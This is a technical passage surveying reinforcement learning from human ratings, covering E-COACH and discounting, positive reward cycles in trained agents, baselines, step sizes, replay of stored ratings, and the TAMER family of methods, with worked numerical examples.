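Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proposed a version of COACH that restores the outer discount. E-COACH, short for episodic COACH, clears its trace at the start of each episode and never decays it. Instead, it multiplies each rating by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began:

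e ← e + ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

θ ← θ + α γ^t f_t e

Since γ^t = γ^k γ^{t−k}, swapping the order of summation now gives

α Σ_k γ^k g_k (f_k + γ f_{k+1} + γ² f_{k+2} + …)

A single factor of γ^t covers both the outer discount and the discount inside the return. The table shows the multipliers for ratings of 1, 0 and 1.

| Update | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| COACH trace, λ = 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
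| COACH trace, λ = 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E-COACH, γ = 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Shah and colleagues analysed E-COACH for three kinds of rating, including immediate reward and advantage. If the rating is the task's immediate reward, the expected update is the same as REINFORCE's, so E-COACH has gradient ascent's usual guarantee of converging to a local optimum or a saddle point (a flat place that is not a peak). If the rating is the advantage under the current policy, the later ratings average zero, leaving the policy gradient with V(s) as the baseline.

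The third kind of rating is 1 when the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 otherwise. The proof treats these ratings as the rewards of a second task. An agent that always matches the target earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and one whose first mismatch comes at step k loses at least γ^k, so only the target policy is optimal in the second task. Another theorem shows that if every optimal policy for the second task is also optimal for the first, a policy learned imperfectly on the second task falls short of the best value in the first by at most Wδ. δ measures how far the learned action probabilities are from the optimal ones in the states the optimal policy visits, and W is a bound on the values. Shah and colleagues take W from the starting state, but it should be the largest absolute value in any state, because a state near a distant reward can have a higher value than the starting state.

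These results need strong assumptions. The trainer must rate every step by exactly the formula in question. The bound also assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for the rating task, but gradient ascent is only guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient is zero. The derivation also keeps the policy fixed for the whole episode, although the algorithm changes it at every step.

Shah and colleagues illustrate their criticism of COACH with a five-state task in which the agent starts in the middle. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. They argue that COACH always goes left because it ignores the discount and behaves as if γ were 1.

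That criticism assumes a trace decay of 1. With λ = 0.5, the multiplier for going left is 9, so COACH correctly favors going right when γ is 0.5. The outer discount doesn't affect this example because the agent's only real choice is its first one. COACH does lack the outer discount, but a different example is needed to show that this does harm.

The experiment doesn't compare the two algorithms either, because it tested E-COACH only against TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values from rewards. The test used a simulated 10 × 10 grid and programmed ratings. Shah and colleagues ran each learner for 150 episodes of at most 1,000 steps and averaged ten runs. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of rating. TAMER did poorly with rewards, which it doesn't add up, and had difficulty with advantages. The measure was average reward. If that was the programmed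 rating, an agent that collected 1s without ever finishing would also have scored well.

The outer discount, γ^t, is a problem on a robot that takes many steps per second. With γ = 0.95 and 33 milliseconds per step, it falls to about 0.01 after three seconds, so later ratings have almost no effect until the next episode begins. A γ of 0.9999 avoids this, but each rating then changes every earlier action in the episode by almost the same amount.

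### When the episode ends at the goal

The proof for target-policy ratings adds up a rating of 1 at every step forever. But many tasks, and their ratings, end when the agent succeeds. Shah and colleagues do not work out that case, but it can be calculated from their definitions.

Suppose the robot is three forward steps from the ball, and the episode ends when it gets there. The person rates forward steps 1 and everything else 0, and γ is 0.95. A perfect run earns

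1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 = 2.85

A robot that steps forward and back forever earns ratings of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ²) = 10.26. The target policy is no longer the best policy for these ratings.

If wrong steps are rated −1, going back and forth earns little, because the ratings nearly cancel. Other loops can still earn much more. Suppose the robot can also roll down a slope from the last position before the ball to where it started. Each lap then has two right steps followed by a wrong one, and earns 1 + 0.95 − 0.9025 = 1.0475. Repeated forever, the loop earns 1.0475/(1 − γ³) ≈ 7.34.

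| Behaviour | Ratings 1 and 0 | Ratings +1 and −1 | Ratings 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps to the ball | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 |
| Forward and back, for ever | 10.26 | 0.51 | −9.74 |
| Two steps forward, then down the slope, for ever | 13.67 | 7.34 | −6.33 |

The three columns agree on which steps are right, and a rule with no memory learns the correct behaviour from any of them. When the ratings are added up, only the third column favours reaching the ball. But with that column an agent can only lose by continuing, so it will prefer any way of ending the episode, including a bad one, unless the person punishes that ending heavily.

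Gradient methods improve a policy through small changes, so it matters whether the update would push a robot that already behaves well towards the loop. Suppose the robot always drives to the ball, apart from rare exploratory steps, and γ is 0.95. At the last position, a step forward has the multiplier 1. With ratings of 1 and 0, a step back followed by two forward steps has the multiplier 0 + 0.95 + 0.9025 = 1.85, so the average update makes the step back more likely. With ratings of +1 and −1, the step back gets only 0.85, which is less than the step forward gets. The slope, where three forward steps follow the −1, gets −1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.857 = 1.71. Its multiplier is larger than the forward step's only when γ is above about 0.81.

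A very large rating for finishing would also help. With 1 for each forward step and 0 for each step back, the rating for reaching the ball must exceed γ/(1 − γ²) to make finishing better than going back and forth. This threshold is 9.7 for γ = 0.95 and 49.7 for γ = 0.99.

### Positive cycles in agents that people trained

Researchers have seen this failure in practice. They call such a loop a positive cycle, a route back to the same state on which the ratings add up to more than zero. The garden loop that earned +1.20 from the average rater is one. Ho and colleagues also calculated the behaviour that would earn the most from each of their 39 raters. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best behaviour for 38 of the raters returned to a state it had already visited.

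The raters seemed to know that a dog would want to collect such ratings. When asked whether a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises or nothing at all, 35 of the 39 chose the scoldings and praises. The cycles also sometimes persisted when people followed one dog as it improved. In their 2015 study, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a scripted dog for eight days. On the last day, the dog walked the garden loop and earned +0.67 on average, and the total was positive for 24 of the 37 people.

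Ratings can avoid positive cycles, although the ones people gave did not. Ho and colleagues simulated teachers who punished the dog moderately for entering the garden or walking backwards along the path, and rewarded it highly for entering the house from the path. All six of their learning algorithms learned the whole task from these ratings, including the four that maximised total reward.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested how far ahead an agent should look when people supply the reward. Their agents learned a model of the person's ratings and then planned to maximise the predicted total, so the results are about the total and not any particular update. One experiment used models of 19 people's ratings for a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. All 19 models led to the worst possible score with γ = 1, and 18 did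 with γ = 0.99. The agents that the researchers watched at γ = 1 drove in circles.

In a second experiment, people on Mechanical Turk trained an agent to navigate a grid of 30 cells. Knox and Stone gave each person an agent with one of five discount factors (γ), from 0 to 1, and kept data from 42 people. The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents learned to reach the goal. Of the 42 people's reward models, 35 contained a positive cycle. Some people adapted. Most of those whose agents had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer with γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Ho and colleagues found no such adjustment, so a developer can't rely on trainers to adapt.

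Knox and Stone then removed the end of the episode, so an agent that reached the goal went back to the start, and the ratings it received there still counted towards its earlier actions. Success was now about the same for all discount factors below 1. When the researchers blocked the usual route after training, nine of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values. The agents that looked further ahead had learned something about where the goal was, as well as which steps to take.

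The same change works in the ball example. If the robot starts again after each success and the sum continues, an agent that always takes the right step earns 20 with ratings of 1 and 0, more than any loop in the table. In a direct update, this means leaving the trace running when the robot returns to the start. The published listing of Real-time COACH already does this, but adding a line to clear the trace after each success would recreate the problem.

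The change may help a direct update less than it helped these planners, because a direct update learns only from places the agent has visited. Knox and Stone's agent updated its estimates for every cell of the grid about 40 times per step. When they replaced it with an agent that mostly updated cells near its current position, the new agent took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the original. They suspect that praise made nearby cells look better than cells the agent had never updated.

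How much this matters depends on how long a loop takes. MacGlashan and colleagues warned that treating human feedback as reward often produces positive cycles, although their own traces add up ratings in the same way. With λ = 0.95 and 33 milliseconds per step, a rating given one second after an action has a weight of only 0.21, and a wheeled robot can hardly complete a loop in that time. The trace for the +4 button, with λ = 0.9999, covers several minutes, so the robot could benefit from looping when that button is used.

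### What is lost without the outer discount

Policy gradient algorithms commonly leave out the outer discount, as COACH does. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, and found that all eight leave it out. Only one of the eight original papers mentioned the omission, and two made false claims about which gradient their formula gives.

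Nota and Thomas showed that the update without the outer discount need not be the gradient of any function, so we can't assume that it is the gradient of some other sensible objective. Their result concerns the expected update, summed over an episode, for actions sampled from the current policy and with exact action values. In October 2026 they revised the paper to correct and clarify some of the mathematics, but kept the main result.

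Their proof uses a task with two decisions. In the first state, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second state, one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing, and either one ends the episode. Each state has its own parameter, and the probabilities of the better actions are p₁ and p₂. The two components of the expected update are

F₁ = γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂

F₂ = p₁ p₂(1 − p₂)

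If F₁ and F₂ were the slopes of some function J, the rate at which F₁ changes with θ₂ would equal the rate at which F₂ changes with θ₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The first rate is γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) and the second is the same without γ, so no such J exists when γ is below 1. Including the outer discount would multiply F₂ by γ, making the update the gradient of γp₁p₂, the expected discounted return.

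The missing factor does no harm in this task, since both components are positive and both probabilities rise. But the result means that, in general, a developer can't identify a quantity that the update increases, and so can't assume that the run will settle at a maximum.

In a second example, learning ends in the worst possible policy. The agent acts in several states but has only one parameter, so it chooses action A with the same probability p in all of them. The discount factor is 0.

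- At the first step, A earns +1 and B earns −1.
- At the second step, A earns −2 and B earns +2.
- At the third step, the agent gets +100 if it chose A at the second step and −100 if it chose B, whatever it does now.

Always choosing A earns 99 in total, and always choosing B earns −99. The first step pushes the parameter towards A by 2p(1 − p) on average, and the second pushes it towards B by 4p(1 − p). The net push towards B is 2p(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the agent ends up always choosing B. It then gets the lowest possible first reward, −1, which is the only reward that counts when γ is 0, and the lowest possible undiscounted total, −99. With the outer discount, only the first step would have counted, and the agent would have learned to choose A.

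The score rule with no memory would do the same if a person rated each step by its immediate reward. A trace would help, because with decay λ the average update is (200λ − 2)p(1 − p), which points towards A once λ is above 0.01. Nota and Thomas note that longer tasks can produce the same failure at discount factors of 0.99 or higher.

The failure depends on states sharing a parameter. According to *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025), the update without the outer discount still reaches the best possible discounted return when every state has its own softmax preferences, because giving one state too much weight then only changes how fast the agent learns there. This result doesn't apply to a policy that works from camera features or a neural network, since its states share parameters.

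Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, looked at the same update from the other side, as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total. The error is

(1 − γ) Σ_s V(s) ∇ Σ_{t≥1} Pr(s_t = s)

where V(s) is the discounted value of state s, and the inner sum is the expected number of visits to it after the start. This is the part the update misses, which is how a change of policy alters the states the agent reaches. Its size is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the example that ended in the worst policy, the true undiscounted gradient is 198p(1 − p) and the error is 200(1 − γ)p(1 − p), so at γ = 0.99 the error is only about 1 per cent.

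The bound holds if there are finitely many states, every episode ends by a fixed time, and both the rewards and the gradient of the log-probability are bounded. Nota concedes that standard neural networks rarely meet the last condition. The constant in the bound grows with the number of states and the length of the episode, so a γ that is safe for a task of 20 steps may not be safe for one of 2,000. Nota also proved that the update converges to a point where the undiscounted gradient is zero if the step sizes meet standard conditions and γ rises towards 1 at least as fast as the step size shrinks. A step size of 1/i at update i, with γ = 1 − 1/i, meets these conditions.

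Nota's guarantee is for the total, so with human ratings it is useful only if the person wants the total to be as large as possible. Suppose the robot's episodes stop after 100 steps, and the person rates forward steps 1 and all others 0. Driving to the ball gets a total of 3, while going back and forth gets 50. Raising λ towards 1 makes the update approximate the gradient of that total more closely, so it more reliably teaches the robot to go back and forth instead of reaching the ball.

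## Choosing baselines, step sizes and exploration for stable learning

Even if an update improves the policy on average, a particular run can still go wrong. Each rating changes the policy, and the policy determines which actions the person rates next. An early streak of one action can make that action so likely that the agent never collects evidence against it. The baseline, the step size and the way the agent picks its actions all affect how often this lock-in happens.

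### How an early streak can decide a run

Take the robot that can creep or drive, and the person who gives 1 for creeping and 2 for driving. The two preferences start equal, and the step size is 0.5. From this start the chosen-action rule favours driving on average. But if the robot happens to creep first, its preference for creeping rises by 0.5, and every further creep adds another 0.5. After n creeps in a row, the robot creeps again with probability 1/(1 + exp(−n/2)). The chance that it creeps for ever is the product of these probabilities:

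0.5 × 0.62 × 0.73 × 0.82 × 0.88 × … ≈ 0.13

The rating for driving does not appear in this product, so the chance would be the same if driving earned 100. The chance depends heavily on the step size, rising to 0.30 for a step of 1 and falling to about 0.0002 for a step of 0.1.

Under the score rule, the first creep also widens the gap between the preferences by 0.5. Later steps shrink, because each creep widens the gap by only q, the robot's current probability of driving. When q is small, each creep raises 1/q by about 1, so after n creeps q is roughly 1/n.

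| Creeps in a row | Chance of driving next, chosen-action rule | Chance of driving next, score rule | Chance of such a streak, chosen-action rule | Chance of such a streak, score rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.094 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.010 | 0.13 | 0.006 |

Under the score rule, the robot is certain to drive eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. However, this may take far longer than anyone is willing to keep rating.

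### What a baseline does within a single run

Subtracting a baseline leaves the score rule's average update unchanged, and textbooks usually justify it as a way to reduce noise. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that it also affects which policy a run ends with. They mostly analysed the natural policy gradient, a variant of the score rule that rescales each update by how strongly the parameters affect the policy. For a softmax with one preference per action, it adds α(f − b)/π(a) only to the preference for the action taken. The average update still favours the better action. But when an action is nearly certain, π(a) is close to 1, so the steps no longer shrink, which is also true of the chosen-action rule.

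The simplest test has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline leaves 2 and 1, the same as the ratings for driving and creeping. A single parameter sets the probability p of the better action. Taking that action raises the parameter by 2α/p, and taking the worse one lowers it by α/(1 − p), so the average change is always +α. Yet in 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5 per cent of runs settled on the worse action at the smallest step size, 14 per cent at the middle one and 22 per cent at the largest. Any baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem, because the worse action then gets a negative net rating and taking either action moves the policy towards the better one.

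A low-variance baseline does not guarantee that the policy learns the best action. For three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues proved that the lowest-variance baseline can leave a run stuck on the second action, while a noisier baseline leads to the best action with probability 1. The lowest-variance baseline is an average of the rewards, each weighted by one divided by its action's probability. If the policy favours the second action and the other two are equally rare, this baseline is close to 0.5, so the second action earns a net 0.2 each time it is chosen and becomes still more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 would give it a negative net reward and make it less likely.

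Chung and colleagues also compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the lowest-variance one, which produce equally noisy updates. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some with the lower baseline settled on the second-best. The baseline also mattered in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the agent had to pass the poorer goals to reach the best one. Low baselines made the policy nearly deterministic early, and with the lowest baseline the agent ended up reaching no goal. With high baselines the agent earned more reward, but its policy remained suboptimal.

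*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) shows when an agent can get stuck repeating one action. If the combined probability of all other actions falls faster than 1/t over a streak of t choices, for example as 1/t², the streak can last for ever. If it falls no faster than 1/t, the agent must eventually try something else. The natural gradient without a baseline makes this probability fall exponentially. Using the policy's average reward as the baseline slows the decline to 1/t, because the average approaches the repeated action's own reward and the rating minus the baseline shrinks to zero. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain the improvement.

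Their guarantee assumes access to the exact average reward, and it allows very long delays. In one simulation with 20 actions and noisy rewards, the agent started with probability 0.88 on an action worth 0.95, while the best was worth 0.97. The agent took about 8 million updates to escape the worse action. A person pressing a key every second without a break would need about 93 days to supply that many ratings.

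The score rule benefits from a baseline too. Van Roy simulated two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.96 and 0.94. Without a baseline, almost every choice earned a reward of 1 and so became more likely, and the run was erratic. Subtracting the running average of the rewards made the rule converge reliably at the same step size.

With human ratings, the program must also decide how to count unrated steps in the baseline. Suppose a person presses +1 for correct actions and otherwise does nothing. If the program averages only the ratings it received, the baseline is 1, every net rating is 0 and the agent learns nothing. If it counts silence as 0 and the agent is correct with probability p, the baseline is about p. A correct action then has a net rating of 1 − p and a wrong one −p, as the score rule requires. The program must subtract the baseline on silent steps as well as rated ones.

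A running average also lags. When a person's praise tapers off, the average stays too high for a while, so correct actions get negative net ratings. This slows learning, but experiments by Chung and colleagues suggest that an average that is too high is safer than one that is too low.

### How large a step is safe

Most theory about step sizes concerns bandits, which are problems with one state. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) showed that the score rule finds the best action with a small constant step, without the shrinking steps that earlier proofs required. *Small steps no more* (2025) proved this for a constant step of any size, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended the result to policies built from features, under conditions on those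 features.

These guarantees describe what happens eventually. *Small steps no more* also reports simulations of a million choices among four actions, with ten runs for each step size. All runs converged with step sizes of 1 and 10, but one run with a step size of 100 was still stuck, as were three with 1,000. The stuck policies almost always chose a worse action.

*Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) measured the risk over limited runs. For two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, it found a step-size threshold close to the gap between the two average rewards. With a step below the gap, the total reward lost to wrong choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices. With a larger step, the loss grows much faster on some problems. The paper tested this with rewards of +1 and −1 that averaged 0.1 for one action and 0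 for the other. The table shows how many of the 10,000 runs lost more reward than choosing at random would.

| Step size | After 5,000 choices | After 20,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 15.5% |

More actions call for smaller steps. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that the step-size threshold for K actions is about twice the gap divided by K. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a harder case with one best action, one nearly as good and many poor ones. As the policy drops the poor actions, their probability shifts unequally to the two good ones. Unless the step is about as small as the square of the gap, the policy settles on one of them at random before it can learn from the rewards which is better. The proof uses a continuous-time approximation of the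 update and requires more than a few actions. Choosing a nearly equal action loses little reward each time, so this result matters most when small differences in ratings stand for large differences in what the person wants.

*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) gives a guarantee for the ordinary step-by-step update. For three actions, 1,000 ratings, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a largest gap of 1, the guarantee requires a step size of about 0.00001, which is too small for a person to train an agent with. If the right action earns +1 and the wrong one −1, the score rule with step size α needs about 3.3/α ratings to raise the right action's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 in one state. That is 33 ratings at a step size of 0.1 and 330 at 0.01.

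Learning from fewer than a hundred ratings therefore requires step sizes for which these guarantees do not hold. Clear ratings compensate for this, because if right actions get +1 and wrong actions get −1, every update moves the policy in the right direction. The risk is greater when the person praises several actions to different degrees or rates the same action inconsistently.

Lattimore and *Small steps no more* both suggest starting with small steps and increasing them once the best action is ahead. This would avoid early lock-in, but it suits human training poorly because people give most of their ratings early, when the steps would still be small.

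### Praise, punishment and stored ratings

Under the score rule, praise loses its effect as the action becomes certain, because the update contains the factor 1 − π(a). Punishment is similarly limited if the agent samples actions from the current policy, because an action that has become unlikely is seldom taken and so seldom receives another −1.

That limit disappears when a program stores ratings and replays them, as Deep COACH does. The program can keep punishing an action after the agent has stopped taking it. Each replay lowers the preference by almost the full step α, because 1 − π(a) is now close to 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem as an objective without an upper bound. Praise adds a multiple of log π(a), which cannot exceed 0, while punishment adds a multiple of −log π(a), which grows without limit as π(a) approaches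 0.

The table shows how 80 replays of one stored rating change an action's probability, starting from 0.5, with two actions and a step size of 0.1. Deep COACH replays each rating about 80 times and uses an importance ratio to correct for the age of the data.

| Update | After 80 replays of +1 | After 80 replays of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score rule without a ratio | 0.93 | 0.0000003 |
| Score rule with the importance ratio | 0.96 | 0.04 |
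| Ratio for punishment only, capped at 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The last row is the method of Le Roux and colleagues. The ratio weakens punishment as the action becomes rare, while praise keeps its full weight. A good action that has become unlikely under the policy can therefore recover. The cap stops a single large ratio from dominating. Deep COACH uses the ratio without a cap.

Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, which generated 16 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems. A program scored each solution +1 or −1. Plain REINFORCE on these stored solutions improved the model at first, then made it worse until most of its answers had no readable result. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than the capped method. When they used uncapped ratios with 60 per cent wrong solutions and a loose limit on the size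 of each update, the share of bad answers rose from 12 to 31 per cent. The scores came from automatic checks, which are more consistent than human raters.

With stored data, the baseline also changes the average update, because its effect averages to zero only when actions are sampled from the current policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline by β adds a term that trains the policy to imitate the stored actions. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds the same effect and concludes that the baseline can no longer be chosen freely.

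This also explains the regularisation that learning from punishment needs. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) presents a method that can train on approvals alone or rejections alone. It finds that learning from rejections is stable only with a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Suppose the reference is the policy that produced the data, with probabilities μ(a), and the penalty is

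β Σ_a μ(a) log(μ(a)/π(a))

Reducing this penalty adds β μ(a) ∇log π(a) to the update for every action, which is the same as adding β to every stored rating. If two actions occur equally often in the data, one rated −1 and the other 0, a penalty with β = 2 changes the ratings to 1 and 2, and the policy settles at probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. With β = 1.1, the action rated −1 ends with probability 0.08, and with β = 0.5 its preference falls without limit.

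The penalty must therefore be at least as large as the worst punishment. If it is exactly that size, it cancels the worst rating, and Le Roux and colleagues object that the policy then learns nothing from examples with that rating. Their ratio avoids this problem. With it, accuracy was highest when correct solutions carried only 10 to 20 per cent of the total weight. If half the solutions are correct, that means subtracting 0.6 to 0.8 from every score, a much higher baseline than the average score of 0.

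Work from 2026 on language models treats positive and negative feedback differently for the same reason. *UP* (2026) removes the limit on updates from positive advantages but still limits updates from negative ones. *ASymPO* (2026) studies models that learn from responses written by older versions of themselves. Good and bad responses can then enter the update at different scales, so their contributions, which should balance, no longer do, and training becomes unstable. Logs may also lack the probabilities needed for the ratio. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) handles such data by fitting a reference model alongside the policy and using its probabilities in the denominator.

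### Greedy choice, few ratings and small batches

A greedy agent always takes its most probable action. If its first action is acceptable and keeps earning positive ratings, the agent will never try the others, even if one of them would have earned more. If the agent instead samples its actions and updates with the score rule, the probability that it repeats one action forever is zero.

Punishment can stop an action from being the policy's most probable choice, but it works slowly when the action's probability is close to 1. Suppose the agent always chooses the more probable of two actions, the person rates it −1 every time, and the step size is 0.5. Lowering that action's probability to 0.5 takes about 11 ratings from 0.9, more than 100 from 0.99 and about 1,000 from 0.999. This may be why the linear COACH policy in the Minecraft experiments sometimes got stuck on one action, though Arumugam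 and colleagues suspected a different cause, the direct mapping from many inputs to a few outputs.

Deep COACH's entropy bonus makes such a policy easier to shift, but it also makes an agent that samples its actions err more often. In a single state with two actions that earn +1 and −1, a sampling agent with Deep COACH's bonus weight of 1.5 settles at a probability of about 0.79 for the right action, while a greedy agent chooses it every time. The bonus also doesn't make a greedy agent try new actions, because it narrows the gap between two preferences without reversing their order.

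Chung and colleagues propose choosing actions from a separate policy that gives every action a minimum probability, and correcting the updates with importance ratios. They prove that the natural gradient then converges for any bounded baseline, provided the minimum probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. When a person is rating a robot, this exploration causes visible mistakes and makes the robot's movements harder to rate. Holding each randomly chosen action for about half a second would make it easier to judge.

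Sparse ratings add to the risk because each one has to count for more. With large steps, the first few ratings largely determine the policy, and the agent may follow it for a long time before the next rating arrives. Averaging several ratings before each update helps. If two actions are equally likely, a batch of eight has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing only one of them, whereas a batch of one always does. Subtracting the batch's own average rating also works. Because that average depends on the sampled actions, subtracting it multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N for a batch of N independent ratings, which leaves its direction unchanged but makes the update always zero when N = 1.

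However, larger batches delay the agent's response to the trainer. Arumugam and colleagues warn that trainers who can't see their feedback changing the behaviour become frustrated and may give up before the agent has learned the task.

### Signs in a log

An early fall in the policy's entropy is the clearest warning. For two actions, entropy is 0.69 nats when they are equally likely, 0.33 at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.06 at 0.99 and 0.01. Successful learning also lowers entropy, so the log should record how many ratings each action has received in similar states. If entropy falls sharply while some actions have no ratings, the policy has settled without feedback on them. A low average net rating is not a concern, but if net ratings stay positive for a long time whatever the agent does, this suggests that the baseline is too low.

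A program that replays ratings should record the log-probabilities of punished actions, which should level off. If they keep falling in a straight line, the punishment has no limit, and the damage may soon spread to other actions through shared weights. Growing gradients are another sign of this problem. Le Roux and colleagues saw the average gradient size rise steadily with uncapped ratios, even in a run whose accuracy still looked good because the training software limited the size of each update.

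The most direct evidence of lock-in is that outcomes depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Baudry and colleagues found that nearly all their runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, so an average over runs describes neither group. A developer should plot the final result of every run separately. Ten runs are too few to rule out rare failures, because a method that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten. With sixty runs, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. Asking a person to train the same agent sixty times is impractical, so this test needs a simulated rater with errors and gaps similar to a person's.

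A simpler test needs no model of the person. The developer gives every action a rating of +1 and runs many sessions of normal length. Because the ratings are all equal, any session that ends with one action's probability close to 1 got there by chance. If this happens often, a smaller step or a baseline should make it rarer.

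## Choosing between a direct update and a learned model of the ratings

The main alternative to a direct update is to train a model to predict the person's ratings, then use its predictions to choose actions or train a policy. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is the best-known method of this kind.

### What TAMER stores

Knox and Stone divide TAMER into three parts.

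1. **Credit assignment.** The program divides each rating among recent steps according to the likely delay, and a step's label is the sum of the shares it receives.
2. **Regression.** Once a step is too old to receive more credit, the program uses it to train a model, Ĥ(s,a), that predicts the label from the state and the action.
3. **Greedy choice.** The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

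Suppose the model has one list of weights per action, so that its prediction is w_a · φ(s). Reducing the squared error between the prediction and the label f gives

Δw_a = α (f − w_a · φ(s)) φ(s)

The learned model's update is the chosen-action rule with the model's own prediction subtracted from the rating. This removes the rule's main fault, because the weights stop changing on average once the prediction equals the average rating. If a person gives 1 for creeping and 2 for driving, the predictions settle at 1 and 2, however often the robot takes each action. The robot still has to try both actions, which a greedy agent may never do.

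Training a model of the ratings produces an estimate of how the person would rate each action, while a direct update produces only a changed policy. If that policy drives with probability 0.99, you can't tell from its weights whether the person gave ratings of 1 and 2 or of −2 and −1, or whether the result was due to chance.

The two methods also treat unrated steps differently. In Knox and Stone's listing, an unrated step enters the regression with a label of 0, so these steps slowly pull the prediction for a praised action back towards 0. In a direct update, unrated steps leave the policy unchanged. A developer who wants unrated steps to have no effect on the learned model either can train it on rated steps only, as Knox and Stone did in their hill-climbing experiment.

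### When mild praise undoes a behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a scenario in which TAMER consistently lost a behaviour because the trainer praised it. Their robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first rewarded staying with many quick presses, which the program summed into a large rating, and then taught the robot to drive forward at the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed. After the trainer rewarded this once, the robot drove forward.

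The regression formula explains the result. Suppose there is one feature for each object, and that with both objects in view the model predicts 5 for staying at the ball and 2 for driving at the cylinder. The single +1 is 4 below the prediction for staying, so the update lowers the weight of each of the two active features by 4α, and the prediction by 8α. With a step size of 0.4, the prediction for staying falls to 1.8, below the prediction for driving. With a step size of 0.1, it takes seven +1 rewards in a row for it to fall below 2.

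A direct update raises the preference for staying after any positive rating, so it can cope with a trainer whose praise tapers off. This holds only if the program doesn't shift the zero point of the ratings. If it subtracts a running average of the ratings, say 3.5, a rating of +1 becomes −2.5 and the direct update also lowers the preference for staying. Subtracting a baseline to make the score rule steadier can therefore bring back the problem that COACH avoids.

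TAMER also failed on the two behaviours that the trainer taught in parts. When the robot had to alternate between the ball and the cylinder, it drifted off course because the cylinder lessons had made it forget some of what it had learned about the ball. When the trainer used the ball as a lure, TAMER's credit window was too short for one rating to reward the whole drive. The forgetting is better evidence against fitting a model than the failed lure, which a longer window might have fixed.

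### Getting more from each rating

A regression can safely reuse old ratings, but a direct update needs a safeguard such as an importance ratio. If a regression replays a stored rating of −1 eighty times with a step size of 0.1, its prediction reaches −0.9998 and stays there, because the error is then almost zero.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, used this property to train a neural network on the video game Bowling. Each rating h applies to the steps from 0.2 to 4 seconds before it. The network learns by reducing

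w (Ĥ(s,a) − h)²

where w is the probability that the person was rating that step. Every step in the window has the whole rating as its target but counts for little in the training, whereas the original TAMER divides the rating itself. When a rating arrives, the program trains on its window at once and stores the steps in a buffer. At regular intervals it also trains on a batch from the buffer, so learning continues between ratings.

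With 15 minutes of human feedback, the agents played better than people, and often better than their own trainers. Reinforcement learning algorithms that used the game's score had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. The replay buffer was one reason for the difference, but Warnell and colleagues also trained the image-processing part of the network beforehand, without any ratings, which left far fewer weights to learn from the person's ratings.

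A stored model can also guide an agent in places where the person gave no ratings. Knox and Stone's planning agents combined the model with known rules for how each action moves the agent. Of the 19 agents that learned the task with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten test positions away from the best route. Agents with lower discount factors did so less often, but Knox and Stone caution that they may also have had less experience in those positions.

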